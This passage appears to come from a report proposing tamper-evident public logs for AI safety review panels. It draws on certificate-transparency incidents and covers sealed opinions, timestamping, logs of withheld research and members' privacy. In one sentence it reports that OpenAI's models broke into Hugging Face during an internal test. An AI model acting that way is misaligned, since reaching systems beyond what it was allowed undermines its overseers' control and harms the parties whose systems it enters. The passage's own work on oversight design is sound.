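Laurie and colleagues acknowledged that a log's operator could show different readers different contents, and that their standard did not solve this. They described "gossip", in which readers compare what they have been shown, as an active area of research. If two readers find conflicting signed roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that the operator misbehaved.

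An AI safety panel could make its roots easy to compare by sending each new one to the developer, a regulator, a civil liberties group and a few newspapers, and asking them all to post it. The developer would want to catch any condition the panel added later, and the panel's critics would want to catch any it removed.

### Certificates that nobody had requested

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google discovered it through the public logs. Chrome had begun requiring authorities to log certificates of this type that January.

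Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the knowledge of the website owners, including Google and the browser maker Opera. But *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) recounts that Google found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs, so outsiders did not have to rely on Symantec's own account of its mistakes.

Public logs worked less well in a later case. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Fina said it was testing its own systems. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not act until September 2025. That month, Zhang (2025) listed them in *Incident Report* and noted that three were still valid.

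In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits three failures in its own monitoring. It did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, did not filter alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them, and had not switched on alerts for all its sites. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It also called the discovery "a lucky one", because most programs that use 1.1.1.1, unlike browsers, do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina, the issuer, could have left these out of the logs.

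An AI safety panel's log would likewise need readers with the knowledge and time to check it. It would also need someone to insist on entries. A regulator could forbid the release of any model without an entry, or large customers could refuse to buy unlogged models.

### Logging a document before publishing it

A panel can log the fingerprint of a confidential document now and publish the text later. Anyone can then calculate the text's fingerprint and compare it with the logged one. If they match, the document existed when the panel made the entry and has not changed since. For example, OpenAI could have logged the fingerprint of the pass mark that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach, then revealed the mark when it released the model's successor. Outsiders would have known that OpenAI had not lowered the mark in the meantime.

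Publishing the fingerprint of a sealed text does little to hide the text if it is easy to guess. If a member's sealed opinion can only be "approve" or "refuse", anyone can calculate the fingerprints of both words and see which is in the log. A whole-number pass mark from 0% to 100% takes at most 101 guesses. Even a long form is guessable if only one box varies.

The panel can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, much as encrypted ballots include random numbers. It keeps the value secret, then reveals it with the text. The value has to be long because a four-digit code would leave only 20,000 combinations for a yes-or-no opinion, which a computer could try almost instantly. A random value of 128 bits leaves more than 10³⁸. Each opinion also needs its own value, because otherwise two opinions that both read "approve" would have the same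 fingerprint.

A dishonest panel might log one fingerprint for "approve" and another for "refuse", then reveal whichever later looked better. The rules should allow one sealed opinion per member per case and set a date for opening all of them. An opinion that stays sealed after that date should count against the panel, even if the panel has lost the random value it needs to prove what the opinion said.

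The panel could also enter a false date. An independent timestamping service can confirm when it received a document's fingerprint without seeing the document itself. *Mandato* (2026) notes that EU law presumes the integrity of timestamps from officially qualified services, which could help if the date mattered in court.

### A log of withheld research

Some safety findings, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, may be too dangerous to publish. But a researcher or company could use danger as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposed publishing each decision to withhold a finding, even when the finding stays secret.

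A committee would decide whether to withhold material from a study. It would include at least the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. The members would assess who could misuse the material and how, how much harm this could do, and whether removing details or limiting access would be enough. They would also choose a level of restriction and a date or condition for reconsidering it. If any of these five elements were missing, that would be a reason to refuse permission to withhold the material.

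The public log entry would then give:

- the level of restriction, which could mean removing dangerous details, sharing the material only with vetted researchers, or delaying publication
- the date for reviewing the restriction
- the type of material withheld
- the names of the committee members who signed the decision

Anyone could challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or a failure to lift the restriction after the review date. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have had no part in the original decision.

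The review date may be the most useful part of the entry, because outsiders can see when it has passed without a new decision. Without seeing the restricted material, they would find it much harder to argue that the restriction was too broad. The listed type of material can also give attackers information. For example, "a method for disabling the biology filter" reveals that such a method exists, while "model weights" reveals little.

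The committee's independence is questionable because the lead researcher helps decide whether to withhold their own findings. In companies, the internal safety team could replace the outside expert when the subject involves proprietary knowledge, but claims about reducing catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer.

Navaie wanted members to sign so that they would reason carefully and challengers would know whom to question. The first BMJ trial gives little support to the first reason, because naming reviewers hardly changed the quality of their reviews. Navaie has not tested the committee procedure in practice, and presented the wider code that contains it as a proposal that still needs validation.

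### A sample entry

The imagined panel that voted 3 to 2 to allow a release if the developer added a filter could publish the following entry. The dates are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | What outsiders could check | Whom it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Case 14, opened 1 March, ruling due 31 March | Whether the panel skipped a case number or missed its deadline | The developer, if it has not announced the model |
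| Model | Name, version and fingerprint of the model file | Whether the developer released the model that the panel reviewed | The developer |
| Evidence | Fingerprints of three test reports, for publication in a year | Whether anyone later changed the reports | The testers, after publication |
| Ruling | 22 March: release allowed once a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks | Whether the panel later weakened the condition | The developer, whose model had a weakness |
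| Reasons | Majority: the filter is enough. Minority: the tests were too brief | Whether the reasons fit the evidence | A dissenter with recognisable expertise |
| Vote | 3 to 2 | How divided the panel was | Dissenters, if other clues narrow the list |
| Interests | One member does paid work for a customer of the developer | Whether the panel knew about the tie | That member, if the work is public knowledge |
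| Members' opinions | Five fingerprints, sealed before the meeting and opened after a year | Whether the ruling matched members' first opinions | Every member, if the opinions are signed |
| Withheld material | Attack instructions, removed from the reports; review due 22 September | Whether the panel reviews the restriction on time | The public, if the description helps an attacker |
| Previous entry | Its fingerprint | Whether anyone changed an earlier entry | Nobody |

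Only someone with access to the model file could check its fingerprint. For most commercial models, that would mean a regulator or an auditor. Developers also update their models often, and even a trivial update changes the fingerprint, so the panel would need a rule for which updates require a new case.

If the model went on sale without a second entry confirming the filter, anyone could see that either the developer had broken the condition or the panel had failed to record its check.

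Before a launch, the first field could reveal an unannounced product. Certificate logs have a similar problem. Laurie and colleagues warned that people can use them to discover website names that would otherwise be hard to find. The panel could open the case under a number, with a fingerprint of the developer's and model's names, and reveal the names at launch. It would need a different rule for models that never launch, such as revealing the names after six months.

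### Missing and false entries

Numbering cases consecutively helps readers of a public log notice missing entries, such as when case 15 follows case 13. The panel should assign the number when a developer applies, so that leaving out a case after seeing how it turned out would create a gap. But numbering cannot reveal a case that the panel never opened, for example because its chair told the developer by phone not to bother applying.

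Receipts would catch some of these omissions. When a certificate log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt promising to add it, usually within 24 hours. If the certificate does not appear by the deadline, the receipt proves that the log failed. A panel could give similar receipts to developers who apply and employees who report a concern. However, a developer that was happy to avoid a review would have no reason to report a missing entry, and an employee might be afraid to.

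A rule requiring a log entry before a model goes on sale would be harder to avoid, but it would not cover models that a developer withholds or uses only internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a log limited to releases would not have included the decision to run that test.

If the log gives a deadline for each case, readers can see when a ruling is late and ask why. The panel might respond by ruling too quickly or by extending every deadline. It could discourage routine extensions by logging each one with a reason and publishing the total each year, but readers could not easily tell whether a ruling was rushed.

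A log also preserves false entries. If a test report contains invented scores, its fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the report since it was logged. Navaie suggested random checks of published research materials, and a panel could let an outside auditor do the same with its cases. If the auditor checked three of twelve cases each year, a single false entry would have a 25% chance of being checked. Someone who made one false entry a year for three years would have a 58% chance of having at least one checked. The auditor would need to see the confidential evidence and might still miss a well-made forgery.

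Conversations before a meeting are the hardest to record. Members who submit sealed opinions before meeting could already have agreed on them by phone. A panel could require members to log any contact with the developer or with one another about a case, but this rule would depend on their honesty. Stricter logging could even lead members to discuss more in private calls, much as the Fed's governors spoke more frankly before their official meeting.

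### Names in a permanent record

A permanent record of names may deter good reviewers. A member who approves a model that later causes harm might see the decision quoted for the rest of her career, with no mention of how uncertain it was at the time.

Role labels, such as "Member C", are one way to avoid this. If each member keeps the same label, outsiders can see whether Member C approves every model from one developer. But anyone who identifies Member C in one case then learns how she voted in all the others. With twelve cases a year, one careless remark could expose all twelve of her votes. Using new labels for each case would expose only one vote, but would also keep outsiders from seeing patterns in how a member votes.

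The panel could also delay publishing its members' names. On the day of the ruling, it would log a fingerprint of the list of members and their labels, so that it could not substitute different names before revealing the list a year later. The delay would protect members while the decision was most controversial, but as at the Fed, expecting later publication could still change what they said.

Keeping names in a public log permanently may also conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased in some circumstances, for example when an organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose. There are exceptions for legal duties and tasks in the public interest, so a government testing office might be able to keep names that a private panel would have to remove.

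If a logged entry includes a name, deleting the name changes the entry's fingerprint, and the log no longer matches the roots that outsiders have saved to detect tampering. Many of those outsiders will also have copies of the name, which will remain after it is deleted from the log.

A panel can avoid much of this by never putting names in the log. It can combine each name with a random value, log a fingerprint of the result, and keep the name and the value in a separate file. The random value keeps readers from finding the name by guessing. If a member has a right to erasure, the panel deletes both the name and the value from that file. The fingerprint stays in place, so the log passes every check. The fingerprint may still count as personal data for as long as someone can link it to the member.

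Deletion works only if nobody else has kept the random value. Members should not keep copies either, because they could then prove their opinions to a briber, as Helios voters can.

To preserve evidence for investigators, the panel could keep the names for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and extend that period for any case under investigation where the law allows. If it logged each deletion with its date and reason, outsiders could at least tell a routine deletion from one made the week after an accident.
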